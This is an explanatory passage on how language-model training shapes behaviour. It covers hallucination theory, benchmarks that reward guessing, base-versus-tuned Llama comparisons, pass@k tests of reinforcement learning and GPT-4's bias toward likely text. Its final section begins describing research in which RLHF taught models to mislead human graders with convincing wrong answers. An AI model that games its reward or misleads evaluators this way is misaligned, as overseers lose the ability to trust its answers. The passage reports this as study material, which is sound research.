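One reason was that reinforcement learning had "no source of truth", so the reward model scored a reply from its text alone, without checking it against facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a reply that is hard to judge this way. Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, completed a dissertation called *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* in 2001. A 2025 version of ChatGPT gave the title as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year as 2002. Both are wrong, but a reader would have to look up the dissertation to notice.

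Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 30 per cent chance of naming the right title, and labelers compare its answer with "I don't know". They prefer the title if it is right or if they fail to notice that it is wrong. If they notice half of the wrong titles, they prefer the guess in 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65 per cent, of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to score guessing higher. They would have to catch more than 71 per cent of the wrong titles to prefer "I don't know" most of the time. Real labelers may do worse than this. In a Stanford dissertation, Mitchell writes that they often prefer an eloquent response to a more factual one.

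Training ChatGPT to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. If caution makes it decline 25 of the 30 it would have got wrong, but also 15 of the 70 it would have got right, its errors fall from 30 to 5 and its correct answers from 70 to 55. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A model that declined only the questions it couldn't answer would lose no correct answers, but ChatGPT's refusals did not match its knowledge that closely. OpenAI noted that it could claim not to know something and then answer correctly when the user slightly reworded the question.

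OpenAI's remaining reason was that the ideal answer in a demonstration depends on what information the model has, but people write demonstrations from their own knowledge. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the work on ChatGPT, explained the problem in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. The news site The Decoder reported his example. Suppose the fine-tuning data contain the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". This fact appears many times in the pretraining text, so the example teaches the model to output information it already has. Now suppose the data also contain a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo", and that the film does not appear in the pretraining text. The answer is correct, but the model could produce it only by guessing.

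The loss treats the two examples alike, so training raises the probability of "Solo". It may also raise the probability of naming a title whenever a question asks for one, even when the model lacks the answer. Conversely, if a demonstrator writes "I don't know" in response to a question the model could have answered, the model learns not to give answers it has.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Kalai and colleagues cite Gekhman and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned models on facts the models did not already know and found that the rate of hallucination first fell, then rose. Schulman expected the same problem when developers train a small model on ChatGPT's answers, since the small model would learn to answer as if it knew more than it does.

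Schulman's remedy combined supervised learning with reinforcement learning. Demonstrations can show a model how to express doubt, challenge a premise or admit a mistake, but they don't teach it when to do so, because the people writing them can't see what the model knows. Reinforcement learning could teach this, because it scores the model's own answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in its summary of the talk listed as Schulman (2023), likewise reports him arguing that supervised learning is not enough to avoid hallucination.

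Schulman acknowledged the obstacles. A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, and 100 lines of code may contain one mistake. Scores learned from rankings give little indication of how much more correct the better answer is, and they depend on human approval, which he described as "what's convincing, what sounds right".

### Why a good predictor states falsehoods

A model can learn falsehoods from mistaken text, such as a web page that names Sydney as the capital of Australia. Kalai and colleagues show that even a model trained on text with no errors should still be expected to produce some.

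Their proof compares writing a true statement with an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is true. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. Any language model can be turned into a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, and rejects it otherwise. The classifier's test is a mixture: half the statements come from the training distribution, and half are false ones picked at random. If m is the classifier's error rate and h is the probability that the model's own output is false, then

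h ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of accepted statements in the model's output and their share in real text.

The proof starts from 2m. Because each half of the test has a weight of one half, 2m is the fraction of false statements that the classifier accepts plus the probability, in real text, of the true statements it rejects. Each accepted false statement adds 1/|E| to that fraction, and the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so the fraction is no larger than the probability that the model outputs an accepted false statement. The probability of the rejected true statements in real text is within δ of the probability that the model outputs any rejected statement, true or false. The model's probabilities of outputting accepted and rejected false statements add up to h. The rejected true statements add at most |V|/|E|, since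 there are at most |V| of them and the model gives none a probability above 1/|E|. Together, these bounds give 2m ≤ h + |V|/|E| + δ, which is the same inequality rearranged.

Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text. One date is true and the other 364 are false. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the classifier's threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is wrong only about the true one, so m is one half. If δ is 0, then by the inequality the chance of a false date is at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7 per cent. The model actually states a false date with probability 364/365, which is almost the same.

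This argument holds only if δ is small, and minimizing the pretraining loss tends to make it small. Suppose accepted statements make up 80 per cent of a model's output but only 70 per cent of real text. Suppose we then multiply the model's probabilities for these statements by 1 + α and rescale all its probabilities to sum to 1. At α = 0, the loss rises with α at a rate of 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10, so a slightly negative α lowers it. Training should find such a simple improvement, unless δ is already near 0.

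The inequality does not force every model to make errors. A model that always answers "I don't know" states nothing false, but its δ is close to 1 because real text rarely consists of that sentence. A model that matched the training distribution perfectly would also make no errors, and its δ would be 0. Kalai and colleagues point out, however, that training such a model would require an impractically large amount of data. The result applies to models between these extremes, which have learned from a lot of text and must assign some probability to things they have not seen.

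The extent of this spreading depends on how often a fact appears in the training data. Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as the fraction of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. Alan Turing showed that such a fraction estimates the chance that the next example will be new. If 20 per cent of the birthday statements in a training set are about people whose birthday appears just once, about 20 per cent of further birthday questions should be about people whose birthday does not appear at all. A base model should therefore get at least about 20 per cent of birthday answers wrong, if birthdays follow no pattern from which it could infer them.

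"About" covers some correction terms, which are large for small datasets. The guaranteed minimum in this case is only about 8 per cent with a million training examples, and about 18 per cent with a hundred million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get close to the singleton rate, so for facts of this kind that rate is roughly the best a calibrated predictor can do.

Spelling is different because it follows rules and a model sees the same words millions of times, so both the classifier and the model make few errors. Models also rarely get famous facts wrong, such as Einstein's birthday, because these appear in many places. Other errors occur because a model is badly suited to the task. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered "2" or "3", probably in part because it receives the word in multi-letter tokens. DeepSeek-R1, which writes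 out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

The inequality holds for any model fitted to the distribution of text, not only for models that predict one token at a time. A different way of producing sentences would therefore not remove the problem if developers still fitted the model to that distribution.

### Calibration before and after tuning

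A chart in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, plots the model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions against how often they were right. In a well-calibrated model, answers given a probability of 70 per cent are right about 70 per cent of the time. The pretrained GPT-4 came close to this, but after reinforcement learning its confidence matched its accuracy less well.

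The theory gives reason to expect this, since tuning replaces the loss that kept the model calibrated. But the comparison involves only one model, from 2023, and the possible answers were just the letters A to D. It is also between the pretrained model and the finished one, so it cannot separate the effect of demonstrations from that of the reward. Miscalibration is also not always a fault. If a model learned to answer "I don't know" about obscure birthdays, it would move away from the distribution of its training text and increase δ, but most users would consider this an improvement.

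### What a guess is worth

Tuning could, in principle, remove the false answers that pretraining produces. Kalai and colleagues think it fails partly because the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that is 30 per cent confident in an answer can therefore expect 0.3 points for giving it, and guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" at any confidence above zero.

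Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs 3 points. The expected score for the same guess is

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8,

and "I don't know" is the better response. In general, if a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above t. A cost of 1 point corresponds to a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 points to 75 per cent and 9 points to 90 per cent. (The paper prints the cost for 75 per cent as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

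Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks. Nine scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining, including SWE-bench, which runs a model's changes to software against a set of tests. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, but an admission of ignorance could still score lower than a passable answer containing a false statement.

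OpenAI's accompanying post, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The first three rows of the table give the published percentages. The other rows give total scores per 100 questions, calculated with different penalties for a wrong answer.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
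| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| No answer | 52 | 1 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs nothing | 22 | 24 |
| Score if it costs 1 point | −4 | −51 |
| Score if it costs 3 points | −56 | −201 |

On accuracy alone, the older o4-mini scores slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. But gpt-5-thinking-mini was still wrong in more than half the cases where it gave an answer, and under either penalty a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten it with a score of 0.

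This account does not exactly fit ChatGPT's original training, because its reward model learned from rankings, and a labeler could rank "I don't know" above an answer they knew to be false. The model had an incentive to guess because labelers missed some false answers. Right-or-wrong scoring matters more for later models, which developers compare on public tests, and for any training that uses such a score as its reward.

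### Objections and replies

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that this idea isn't new, and that three years after ChatGPT the industry had reduced the failure rate only moderately. Kalai and colleagues agree that others had noticed the problem with right-or-wrong scoring, and that several exams for people already deduct marks for mistakes. They add that the many published tests for hallucination have little effect while the main tests reward guessing, so the main tests have to change.

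A more serious problem is that the figures in the table do not show that the tests caused any particular model to guess. OpenAI writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The proposed effect is indirect: developers prefer methods and versions that score well. That is plausible, but the two models in the table differ in many ways besides how OpenAI chose them, and the comparison does not show what would have happened under a different scoring rule.

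The definition of truth is also open to question. *Innovation* (2026) describes a framework from an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in which a fact is a statement that the source documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would then hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. This is less of a problem for the 2025 paper, which defines valid statements separately and assumes only that the training text is among them. But that paper still classifies every response as either valid or false, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is invented throughout. It also does not count a reply about mobile phones as an error when the user meant landlines but the prompt did not specify the type of phone. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

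Evaluations that penalize wrong answers also have to set the size of the penalty. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) mention that Anthropic used an evaluation in 2026 that gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Under that rule, a model still gains by guessing whenever it is more than 50 per cent confident. That threshold may be fine for a question about the meaning of an abbreviation but not for one about the load an elevator can carry. Even the same question can need different penalties in different settings, since a wrong birthday does little harm in conversation but could do a lot in a hospital that uses it to identify a patient.

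Kalai proposes stating the scoring rule in the prompt so that the model can adjust to it. Whatever the threshold, the best behaviour is then to answer when confidence exceeds it and abstain otherwise. Testers can check this by varying the threshold and counting errors, without having to agree on one correct penalty.

Horokh and Rizzo describe an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. In a modified version, each model answered the same question twice, and its answer was replaced with "I don't know" if it judged that the two answers disagreed. This modification lowered both the hallucination rate and accuracy. All four models abstained more often when the prompt stated the scoring rule. The modification improved their net scores in that case, but made them worse when the prompt left the rule out.

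This is good evidence that current models respond to a stated rule, at least on short questions. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because people who ask a chatbot for a date or a dosage rarely say what level of confidence they require. A model might learn to be careful only when the prompt mentions a penalty. Kalai and colleagues offer their thresholds as a practical way to improve tests, but concede that a penalty matched to real harm would depend on the problem, the application and the user.

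Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, although people sometimes read the theory as proof that it is. A program with a database of answers and a calculator that answered "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Caution does not require better knowledge. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Searching the web helps with obscure facts, but if the search finds nothing, right-or-wrong scoring still favours guessing.

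### Rates in 2026

The website Live in the Future reports hallucination rates for three models from the spring of 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The rates were 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. The figures are second-hand, and newer models have since replaced all three.

The 86 per cent rate for GPT-5.5 is presumably the share of questions it answered wrongly, rather than abstaining, among those it did not get right, because it answered 57 per cent of all the questions correctly. On that reading, it was wrong on about 37 per cent of all questions and abstained on about 6 per cent.

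All three models were among the strongest available at the time, but they differed greatly in how often they guessed. GPT-5.5 also scored highest of the three on a general index of ability, so high general ability evidently did not stop a model from guessing often. The figures don't show which part of each developer's training caused the difference.

### Prediction, demonstrations or scoring

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Text prediction explains why the answers were wrong and why they varied, since a model that has hardly seen a fact spreads its probability over many dates. It also explains why the model simply stated a date each time, because most texts that mention a birthday do the same.

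Text prediction does not explain why the tuned model gave the user this reply. The scatter in its answers was a sign that it didn't know, and asking the question twice would have revealed this. The user had also explicitly allowed it not to answer. During tuning, the developers either failed to train the model to admit ignorance when its answers scattered, or trained it to ignore that sign. Demonstrations like the one about *Solo* could have this effect, and so could a reward that gives nothing for abstaining. Both causes would produce the same output, so telling them apart would require training copies of one model that differ only in the demonstrations or only in the scoring.

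OpenAI's 2022 announcement of ChatGPT suggests that both the demonstrations and the reward model contributed to its false answers. The people who wrote the demonstrations could not tell what information the model had learned, and the reward model could not check whether the answers it scored were true. The announcement does not include an estimate of how much each contributed.

The cause of ChatGPT's mistake about the Go channel is even harder to identify. The line that closed the channel was in the user's message, so the mistake wasn't about a rare fact. A weakness in reading code could explain it, and so could training that favoured naming a fault over saying there was none.

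## What tuned models kept from next-token training: Llama and GPT-4 tests

Meta released both the base Llama 2 models and the versions tuned from them, so researchers can compare the two to see what tuning changes. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared them one token at a time.

### Where the two models disagree

The tuned model, Llama-2-7b-chat, first answered a request by choosing its most probable token at every step. For each position in the answer, the researchers then gave the base model the request and everything the chat model had written up to that point, and the base model ranked all possible next tokens by probability. The chat model's token has a place in this ranking, called its base rank. A position is "unshifted" if the base rank is 1, meaning both models rank the same token first, "marginal" if it is 2 or 3, and "shifted" if it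 is greater than 3.

Across 1,000 requests, 77.7 per cent of positions were unshifted, 14.5 per cent marginal and 7.8 per cent shifted. The paper reports slightly lower shifted shares, between 5 and 7 per cent, for three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. Developers had tuned two of those three models without reinforcement learning, and much the same tokens shifted in all three pairs.

Most of the shifted tokens related to style or safety. Words such as "Thank", "Here" and "Remember" begin a polite opening, a list or closing advice, while "However", "sorry" and "cannot" often appear in warnings or refusals. In an answer about the Chihuahua, the breed's name and the facts about its weight and length were mostly at unshifted positions. The two models' predictions also became more similar as an answer went on. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's choice was on average among the base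 model's top five, and near the end the base model gave it a probability close to 1.

Lin and colleagues see this as direct support for the LIMA study's superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that tuning teaches a model little beyond the format of its answers.

The percentages are less conclusive than they look, because the base model was always continuing the chat model's text. Once an answer has named a breed of dog, its weight is an obvious thing to mention next, but predicting each next word doesn't show that the base model could have written the answer itself. Without the chat model's text, base models often repeated the question or made up more questions, as GPT-3 did with the frog story. When the base model was given the opening words "Thank you for asking! The", it could go on to answer fluently, so whether it attempted the task at all depended on a few shifted tokens at the start.

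The percentages also give every token the same weight, as the next-token loss does. Suppose a base model gives Sydney a probability of 0.6 as the capital of Australia and Canberra 0.4, and tuning reverses them. The answer changes from wrong to right, but the position counts only as marginal because Canberra has a base rank of 2, and every other token in the answer may be unshifted. "Cannot" was one of the tokens that shifted most often. It can be a matter of tone in a refusal, but it determines the answer in a reply about whether two medicines are safe together.

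### A base model with three examples in its prompt

If tuning mainly teaches a style of answering, a good prompt should be able to supply it. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt for base models, called URIAL. It begins with a general description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, followed by three requests with answers. The requests concern renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answers copy ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where suitable and a short summary. In the third answer, the assistant consoles the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests better ways to deal with the theft.

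The researchers tested this prompt on 1,000 requests. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 of them on a scale of 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement. ChatGPT scored the answers to the other 200, which tested safety. The table gives the averages.

| Base model | No examples | Three examples | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7b | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
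| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With three examples in the prompt, both base Llama models closed most of the gap with their tuned versions or surpassed them. As with GPT-3's few-shot prompts, the examples contained almost no information that could help with the test requests, so the base models must already have been able to produce most of what they wrote.

Language models assigned these scores, though, and they can rate an answer highly for its style rather than its content, as GPT-4o did in Raghavendra and colleagues' mathematics test. When the examples in the prompt had plain, short answers, Llama-2-7b averaged only 3.18. Its score for factual accuracy was 3.56 with the plain examples and 4.16 with URIAL, although URIAL did not supply the relevant facts. The longer format may have helped the model use more of what it had learned, or GPT-4 may have given tidy answers higher scores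 for accuracy. Human comparisons agreed with the automatic ones 87.8 per cent of the time, but people can have the same bias.

Tuning also did some damage that a change of style would not explain. Base Mistral, given the three examples, correctly answered "Meta" when asked whether Facebook had changed its company name, while the tuned version said there had been no change. Lin and colleagues suspect that tuning had made the model forget. They also found that the base models with URIAL were weak at code and mathematics, and say that tuning may still be necessary for those tasks and for agents that interact with their surroundings.

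### "Unlocking" and the share of compute

OpenAI had described its own training in similar terms almost two years earlier, when it announced InstructGPT in January 2022. It wrote that one way to think of the process is that it "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. It reasoned that the process could teach the model only a limited amount because it used less than 2 per cent of the compute and data of pretraining.

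Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, while training the 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model took 60, or about 1.6 per cent as much. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion operations a second.

The small ratio of tuning compute to pretraining compute is a reason to expect that tuning added little, but it doesn't measure how much tuning added. Most of GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days of pretraining used text that had nothing to do with answering requests. Tuning used less compute but focused largely on that skill, so InstructGPT may have had more useful training in it than GPT-3 did.

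A little training can also change a model a lot, as Ziegler and colleagues' sign error showed. In experiments that Lin and colleagues cite, tuning a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on one instruction dataset cut its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 36.9 to 2.8. Training did harm in both cases, and abilities are probably easier to lose than to gain. But in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, further tuning improved reasoning too.

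The Llama tests and the compute figures support a moderate version of OpenAI's claim. Much of the knowledge in a tuned model's answers, and some of its skill, was available in the base model. Neither shows a limit to what more training, or a different reward, could add.

### One attempt or a hundred

In 2025 the debate turned to a kind of reinforcement learning in which a program grades the model's answers. The reward is 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the reference answer, or if code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Developers had used this method to build models that write out long chains of reasoning, and many people believed that it taught the models new ways to reason. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested that belief with a measure called pass@k in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025).

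For each problem, the model makes k attempts, and the problem counts as solved if at least one is correct. If each attempt has an independent probability p of being correct, then the chance of solving the problem is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The score on a test is the average over its problems. Here is an invented test with two problems:

| | Chance per attempt on A | Chance per attempt on B | pass@1 | pass@128 |
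|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model is four times as good. With 128 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92 per cent chance of solving B, while the trained model never solves B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. At k = 1, the models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the base models they started from. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics test. On the Minerva test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 declined.

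A wrong argument can end in the right number, so the researchers checked whether the base models had succeeded by lucky guessing. They read the reasoning for the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern also held for programs, which are very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. However, the starting models in the coding experiments had already had some tuning, so those experiments are not a comparison with pretraining alone.

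Reduced variety explains only part of the decline. Reinforcement learning usually makes a model's outputs more alike, and a model that makes nearly the same attempt 128 times gains little from the extra attempts. When the researchers raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

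Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. On two competition problems, these solutions were among the ones the base model was most likely to write. They conclude that the training made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and did not give it new kinds of reasoning. But a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model beat its base model at every k they tried.

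Whether this means that reinforcement learning adds no ability depends on how many attempts should count. The researchers acknowledge that a program picking tokens at random would eventually write a correct proof given an astronomical number of attempts, but they answer that the base models needed only 128 or 1,024, which is easily feasible. However, someone who asks for a solution usually gets one attempt. A correct answer among 127 wrong ones is useful only if there is a way to identify it, and outside mathematics and code there is often no reliable one.

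Reliability matters even more for long tasks. If a model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, it completes 100 independent steps without a mistake in about 0.6 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it does so in about 37 per cent. Making good solutions more frequent can therefore greatly increase how often a model completes a long task, even if it learns no new kinds of step.

The findings may also depend on how the models were trained. Yue and colleagues sampled eight attempts per problem in their own training runs. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one of the eight is correct is 0.8 per cent. Usually all eight earn 0, so the scores provide no basis for preferring one over another. A curriculum, which usually starts with easier problems and moves on to harder ones, could help by raising the success rate before the model reaches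 the hard problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disagrees with Yue and colleagues and argues that this kind of training can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

Yue and colleagues had allowed for such a result. Increasing the number of attempts in training from 8 to 32 slightly improved pass@k, and they did not rule out that much larger training runs would overtake the base model. They also suggested that models might need to act over many turns in an environment to gain new experience. Their conclusion is well supported for the models they tested, which had up to 32 billion parameters, but their results don't show that it holds for reinforcement learning in general.

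### The pull of likely text

The tests so far concern which abilities a tuned model inherits from pretraining, but it might inherit weaknesses too. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for such weaknesses in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both tuned models, using tasks where the probability of a text should make no difference.

One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" Decoding is mechanical, so someone who knows the rule can apply it to nonsense as well as to sense. The researchers used three sets of 100 sentences. The first came from a news site, for example "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the second, they replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length: "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle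 of their own?" For the third, they shuffled the words in each sentence of the second set, keeping the first and last in place: "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the news sentences correctly but only 13 per cent of the shuffled ones. The table gives its accuracy on this and three other tasks. In Pig Latin, a speaker moves the opening consonants of each word to the end and adds "-ay". In article swapping, the model must swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it.

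| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| Decoding Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping articles | 83% | 2% |

McCoy and colleagues had predicted this from the training objective, using Bayes' rule. Finding the most probable output for a given input is the same as finding the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

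The second factor is how probable the output is as a piece of text, whatever the input. If a model has mastered the cipher, the first factor is zero for every output but the right one, and the second makes no difference. If the model is unsure, the second factor counts. Suppose that after reading an enciphered word, the model gives the first factor as 0.9 for "owl" and 0.1 for "own", and that "own" is 100 times as probable at that point in the sentence. The products are then in the ratio 0.9 to 10, and the model gives "own" a probability of about 92 per cent. (The argument does not require the model to carry out this calculation, only to behave roughly as if it did.)

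GPT-4's mistakes fit this account. When the researchers changed one word in each news sentence to a similar but unlikely one, GPT-4 wrote the original word more often than the unlikely one, which was the correct answer. It decoded "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own", and changed a plan to work with otters into one to work with others.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

The unlikely sentences could have been harder to spell or read, so the researchers matched the replacement words for length in letters and tokens, and checked that the enciphered inputs in the three sets were about equally probable. GPT-4 also spelled 99.9 per cent of 1,000 single-token words correctly, so a failure to identify the letters inside tokens can't be the main problem. Article swapping is the weakest of the four cases because likely answers there come with likely inputs, which makes the two effects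 hard to separate.

Rot-13 is an unusually clean check because encoding and decoding are the same operation: the alphabet has 26 letters, so shifting by 13 twice returns the original text. Yet GPT-4 was right 51 per cent of the time when decoding into ordinary English sentences and 21 per cent of the time when encoding the same kind of sentence.

Counting gave similar results. GPT-4 answered 30 when given a row of 30 identical letters, and also when given 29. Larger numbers are harder to count to, but they also tend to be rarer in text, so the researchers compared size and frequency as explanations for GPT-4's accuracy. For counting letters, accuracy had a correlation of 0.88 with the frequency of the correct number in web text and 0.76 with its size. For counting words, the figures were 0.84 and 0.70. The researchers also compared numbers at least twice as common as their near neighbours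 with the numbers one and two places to either side, which kept the average size the same. GPT-4 did much better on the common numbers.

Accuracy depended on how common the task was, as well as how common the answer was. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the news sentences encoded with letter shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are the most common in web text, and fewer than 3 per cent with any of the other 22. Its accuracy was 82 per cent for a shift of 1, 76 per cent for a shift of 3 and 2 per cent for a shift of 2. It could sometimes multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it never managed to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. It sorted words into alphabetical order 80 per cent of the time and into reverse alphabetical order 32 per cent of the time. It sorted numbers about equally well into ascending and descending order, which web text mentions about equally often.

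### Pretraining or tuning?

These experiments did not include base models. McCoy and colleagues attribute the effects to next-word prediction and leave instruction tuning for later work because pretraining takes much longer. Like the compute figures, this is a reason to look at pretraining first, but it doesn't measure how much pretraining contributed to the effects.

Some of the results would be hard to blame on tuning. No labeler is likely to have rewarded GPT-4 for decoding a shift of 3 but not a shift of 2, whereas the frequency of the two ciphers on the web explains the difference well. (It doesn't explain everything. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in the web collection the researchers searched, but GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, and its mix of documents may be different.)

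The change from "owl" to "own" is less clear. A model that learned from human judgements to be helpful may also have learned to fix what looks like a typo. People do something similar. In one experiment the paper cites, readers often took "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle. Pretraining and tuning could both push the model towards the likely sentence, and separating their effects would require testing base and tuned versions on the same items.

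Whatever the cause, the effect makes mistakes harder to notice. Given a cipher with a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." With a shift of 10, it sometimes produced famous quotations, including the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. A reader who couldn't decode the message might accept these answers because they are fluent.

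GPT-4's difficulty ratings would not have warned users that its answers were wrong. The researchers collected 15 of its wrong answers on counting, article swapping and a rare cipher. After each one, they asked GPT-4 to rate the question's difficulty from 1 to 10, and it answered 1 every time.

### After training for reasoning

A simple prompt may not show everything a model can do, so McCoy and colleagues repeated the cipher tests with prompts that led the models through the work step by step. The models decoded much more accurately, but common shifts and likely sentences were still easier for them.

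OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was a stronger test because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason in steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave it some of the same tasks. On the shift cipher, its accuracy still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable sentences to 92 per cent for the most probable, though it was much more accurate than GPT-4 on both.

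The number of tokens o1 used while reasoning gave a second measure of difficulty. On all four tasks where the researchers varied the probability of the answer, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. Its accuracy was still lower in those cases, so the extra reasoning evidently didn't make up for the difficulty.

Task rarity affected o1 much less than it had affected earlier models. In the original tests, o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions of all five tasks, including forming acronyms from the second letters of words, where GPT-4 had scored 3 per cent. Its scores were often too close to 100 per cent to show a difference easily, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When the encoded sentences were unlikely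 ones, it was better at decoding a letter shift of 13 than a shift of 12. On acronyms, it scored 100 per cent on the common version and 99.9 per cent on the rare one, but used far more tokens on the rare one.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the preference for likely text could affect o1 in two ways. It may influence each step as o1 writes out its reasoning, as it does in other models. It may also lead o1 to choose the line of reasoning that ends in a more plausible answer. OpenAI hid the reasoning from users, so the researchers could not check either idea.

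o1 improved on GPT-4 so much that the 2023 figures do not describe language models in general. But the direction of the effect was the same in all six models that the o1 study compares, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) also describes the effect as holding across a range of models and tasks. o1-preview is two years old, so its results cannot show whether the effect persists in the models of 2026. Those models may be so accurate on such simple tasks that only harder tasks, or a count of reasoning tokens, would reveal it. A new test would also have to stop the model from running code, because a short program decodes "owl" as easily as "own".

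## Wrong or flattering answers that human graders approved

GPT-4's mistakes on ciphers followed the probabilities of ordinary text. Reinforcement learning on human judgements can add another problem by making wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known right answers.

### Three minutes for a passage, ten for a program

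In one task, the model answered questions about passages from the QuALITY dataset, which are about 5,000 tokens long. It chose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one, then wrote an argument for its choice. In the other task, it wrote Python programs to solve exercises from the APPS dataset. Each exercise had 34 tests on average, and a program had to pass all of them to count as correct.

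The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for each task, then trained both further with PPO. For the questions, they tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter prompts and compare two models' replies.

The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators had usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest APPS tests and 0 otherwise. This reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

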